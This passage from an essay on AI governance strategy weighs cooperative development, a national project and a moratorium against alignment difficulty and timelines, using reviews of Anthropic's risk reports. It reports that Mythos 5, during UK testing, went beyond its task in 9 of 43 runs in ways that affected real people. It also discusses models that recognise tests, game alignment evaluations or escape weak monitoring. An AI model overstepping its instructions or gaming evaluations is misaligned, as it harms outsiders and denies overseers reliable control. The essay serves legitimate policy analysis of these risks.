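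| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly if less than ten years are left | Cooperative development |

When advanced AI is more than twenty years away, the researchers prefer cooperative development, even if alignment is very hard. Someone might find a safer way to build AI in that time, and people who campaigned for a halt too early could use up their political support before it mattered. A national project started this early would provoke rivals and speed up AI development without gaining its advantage any sooner.

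If alignment is easy but time is short, a national project's AI would probably obey the project, while shared rules and defences would not be ready. But if only two or three years are left, the researchers lean towards a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because no society could adapt that quickly to what the AI might invent.

At moderate difficulty, regulators can't rely on tests, so the researchers would still consider a central project at levels 5 and 6 with ten or fifteen years to go. At levels 8 and above, it hardly matters who wins a race, because nobody could control the winning AI.

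The map supports weaker conclusions than it seems to, because the researchers assumed that all three approaches were feasible, that China might negotiate in good faith, and that the reader had no prior preference among the approaches. Someone who thinks a national project would start a war could reasonably oppose one everywhere on the map, though a little less strongly where timelines are short and alignment is easy.

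The preferred approach also depends on takeoff speed and the offence-defence balance. A slow takeoff favours cooperative development because laws and defences have time to spread. A fast takeoff favours a strategic-advantage project, which can act without consulting anybody. It is also the best reason for a moratorium, but governments would need a slow takeoff to negotiate one. If attackers will have only a temporary advantage, a single project might hold back dangerous technology until defences catch up. If the advantage will be permanent, the researchers lean towards a moratorium.

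### What if nobody knows the region?

The main criticism of the map is that it assumes people know which region they are in. One reader argued that cooperative development is the right choice only if alignment is almost certainly easy. In this reader's view, even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, because a moratorium delays the benefits of AI, whereas misalignment could kill everyone. The same reader thought that for a strategic-advantage project to be the right choice, its country would also have to win the race, and its victory would have to be better than the rival's.

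The researchers largely conceded the main point. They said each preference holds only if the timeline and the alignment difficulty are known, and that a moratorium would probably look better in a full calculation with probabilities than it does on the map. But they disagreed about the risks of attempting one. A moratorium that only half works could leave careful developers without the lead they need to build defences, and it is also the approach governments are least likely to adopt.

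To illustrate both points, suppose there are only three possible regions, and each approach has the following value in each. The numbers are invented.

| Region | Cooperative development | Strategic-advantage project | Moratorium that holds | Moratorium that half works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, medium timeline | 90 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Easy alignment, short timeline | 50 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
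| Hard alignment, short timeline | 5 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Someone who knew the region would pick a different approach in each row. Someone who didn't would have to weight each value by the chance of being in that region. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, cooperative development is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 61. Here are the results for four sets of beliefs, with the regions in the same order:

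| Chance of each region | Cooperative development | Strategic-advantage project | Moratorium that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | **73.5** | 58 | 68 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 53.5 | **68** | 65.5 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 61 | 54 | **66.5** |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 27 | 30 | **62.5** |

The third row supports the critic. Its most likely case is easy alignment with a medium timeline, where cooperative development is the best choice. But the moratorium is still the best choice overall, because there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and the other two approaches are worth almost nothing if it is.

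The researchers' reply matters just as much. With the beliefs in the third row, a moratorium that half works is worth only 21, so attempting one beats cooperative development only if it has at least an 88% chance of holding. With the beliefs in the last row, where hard alignment is the most likely case, a 39% chance of holding is enough for the attempt to beat the national project. People who agree about how hard a moratorium would be to enforce may therefore still disagree about attempting one, because they disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard.

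People also disagree about whether a moratorium could hold. Another reader thought that limiting large training runs would delay dangerous AI by a year or two at best, since better algorithms will eventually let people build it on personal computers. Someone else answered that governments already control pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine, and could control chips in much the same way. But some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and a country that can tolerate some illegal drugs may not be able to tolerate an engineered plague. The best answer is that a few smuggled chips are not yet enough to build superintelligence, and may not be for many years.

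### How much time is left?

Forecasts made in 2026 place most of the probability in the map's first two columns. AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. If it were equally likely to arrive at any point in that range, the chance of it arriving in under five years would be about 44%. Transformative AI requires less capability, so it should arrive somewhat earlier.

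Single dates are easy to misread. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI becoming superhuman in 2027 in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later had to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail, and a government that plans for the most likely year may choose a different approach from one that plans for the median. In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 had the United States and China not made a deal.

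Economists allow for much slower change. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median American adult in their survey expected AI to raise GDP by 8% by 2030, which falls between these two scenarios.

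Even in the extreme scenario, people still do more than half of cognitive work in 2030. A short timeline is still possible, because AI might be able to do a job years before employers reorganise around it. The economy may therefore show few signs of how close transformative AI is until quite late.

The most direct evidence on speed is held by developers, and outsiders can see very little of it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave unusually deep access to its data to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Some supporters of a moratorium would use this kind of event as a trigger.

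According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. A government choosing between the first and second columns would want to see this evidence, but competition between developers is one reason it stays secret.

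### How hard is alignment?

The evidence on alignment difficulty is weaker still. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch most of the remaining problems before they caused a catastrophe. It also says this argument could fail if, for example, models recognise tests more often than the company believes or their abilities change suddenly as they get larger. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

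In October, three METR researchers checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

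Their reason matters more for the map than their rating, because limited capability stops being reassuring as models improve. It is also almost no evidence about whether alignment is at level 3 or level 8. The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper review might find better evidence in either direction.

An incident during British government testing gives some evidence against the easiest levels. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet and switched off the safeguards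 that protect public versions, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. Still, established training methods evidently did not keep the model within its instructions.

The incident is poor evidence for or against the hardest levels, because testers noticed what Mythos 5 did and the worst cases involve models that misbehave only when nobody can tell. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because it is aligned, or because training taught it to game them. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop common standards before anyone audits against them.

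### Where the map points in late 2026

On this evidence, level 1 or 2 looks unlikely, nobody can rule out level 8, and the timeline is probably short or medium. The researchers disagree most about what to do under these conditions, with preferences ranging from strictly supervised cooperation to a national project to a moratorium. The uncertainty favours a moratorium, provided it would hold. As of December 2026, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit any training run, so a government would need strong reasons to think that alignment is hard before choosing a moratorium. One advantage of starting with cooperation is that it is easier to abandon.

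The map also treats the timeline as fixed, although each approach would change it. A national project that pooled chips could bring transformative AI sooner, and a successful halt would delay it. Plan A, the deal that would postpone superintelligence until 2040, tries to make conditions safer instead of choosing the best approach for current conditions. It has features of both cooperative development and a moratorium, since many companies would keep working, but under a ceiling.

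Plan A's creators call it the "least bad plan we currently know of". They compare it with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. The option they like least is continuing the current race, which they think carries a "scarily high chance" of human extinction or global dictatorship, even if the country or company that wins is the lesser evil.

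They do not expect Plan A, their favourite, to happen. Timewell, a Japanese company that explains AI to executives, reports that they give it a 3 to 15% chance and think Plan D, which has no global deal, is the most likely at 25 to 50%.

The comparison is also somewhat lopsided. Larsen (2026), one of Plan A's creators, says in a list of suggestions for further research that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth. The rivals Larsen links to include Aschenbrenner's project and the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues. Plan A may look worse beside its rivals than it should, because working out a plan in detail exposes problems that a sketch can hide, such as the threats to bomb data centres. But people who have spent a year on one plan may also have grown attached to it. In an online discussion, one participant preferred Plan S, which would aim to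 provide more than 25 years of extra time, or a version of Plan A that relied on restricting chips and might provide 15 to 30 years.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, divides the plans into those that aim for a global pause and those for a world that fails to get one. In the second kind, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, perhaps two months or six. They use their most advanced models for alignment research during the pause, before releasing anything. Alexander thinks humanity's chances are best with a global pause but wants the second kind of plan ready as a backup.

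Alexander uses the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop now whether or not others do. He objects that this would give up the backup while doing little or nothing to improve the chance of a global pause. In the example above, a unilateral stop would count as a moratorium that only half works. Campaigning for a treaty is much less risky, because if nobody signs it, the careful developers still have their lead. The 3 to 15% estimate is therefore a good reason not to stop alone in the hope of getting a deal, but it isn't a reason to give up on one.

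### Good and bad versions

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson considered only whether the West should have one project or several, and they were less willing to say which conditions would favor each. They could not tell whether a merger would ease or worsen the race with China or the risk of model weights being stolen. A merged project's better security would probably stop weaker thieves, but China is among the most capable and would try harder to steal the weights.

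They lean against centralising but call its overall effect very unclear, and they think nobody should be very confident that it would be good. They also list what could prove them wrong:

- **Security.** It might be possible to protect one project well enough, but not several. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several, but say they are not security experts.
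- **Regulation.** Officials might fail to reduce racing between separate companies, which looks more likely now than it did in 2024.
- **China's response.** China might be unable to speed up much, in which case a merger would widen the American lead. Its shortage of advanced chips points this way.
- **Design.** Someone might invent a single project that sells its AI widely and is hard to use for a coup. They had seen no convincing design.
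- **The balance of risks.** They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for a small reduction in that risk.
- **The versions on offer.** A very good single project might become politically possible, or every achievable arrangement with several projects might be bad.
- **Inevitability.** If centralisation is coming anyway, the argument against it is beside the point.

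China's chips and weak American regulation both favour a single project somewhat more than they did when Hadshar and Davidson wrote. The effect of the government's behaviour in 2026 is less clear. The administration regulated by unpublished rules and, according to one federal judge, punished a company for criticising it. This weakens the case for several regulated projects, but it weakens the case for a single project under the same administration even more.

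Hadshar and Davidson noticed that a single project and several projects both need a competent government to go well, whether to run the one or to regulate the several. Good versions of both therefore tend to be possible at the same time. Someone who supports a merger because officials are bad at regulating companies has to explain why the same officials would be good at running the merged project.

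They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. A single project could be an accountable body that shares its models, or a monopoly that gives a few well-connected people unchecked power. Rules for several projects could prevent disasters, or waste safety researchers' time without preventing any. That seems right, but the choice between one project and several still matters, because a government can rewrite a bad rule more easily than it can take power back from a bad monopoly.

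They advise working on improvements that would help in either case, such as cheaper security and ways to stop anyone from giving an AI secret loyalties. If there are several projects, they suggest a central body that would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Amodei, who runs an AI project himself, has proposed a law that would give the American government a similar power.
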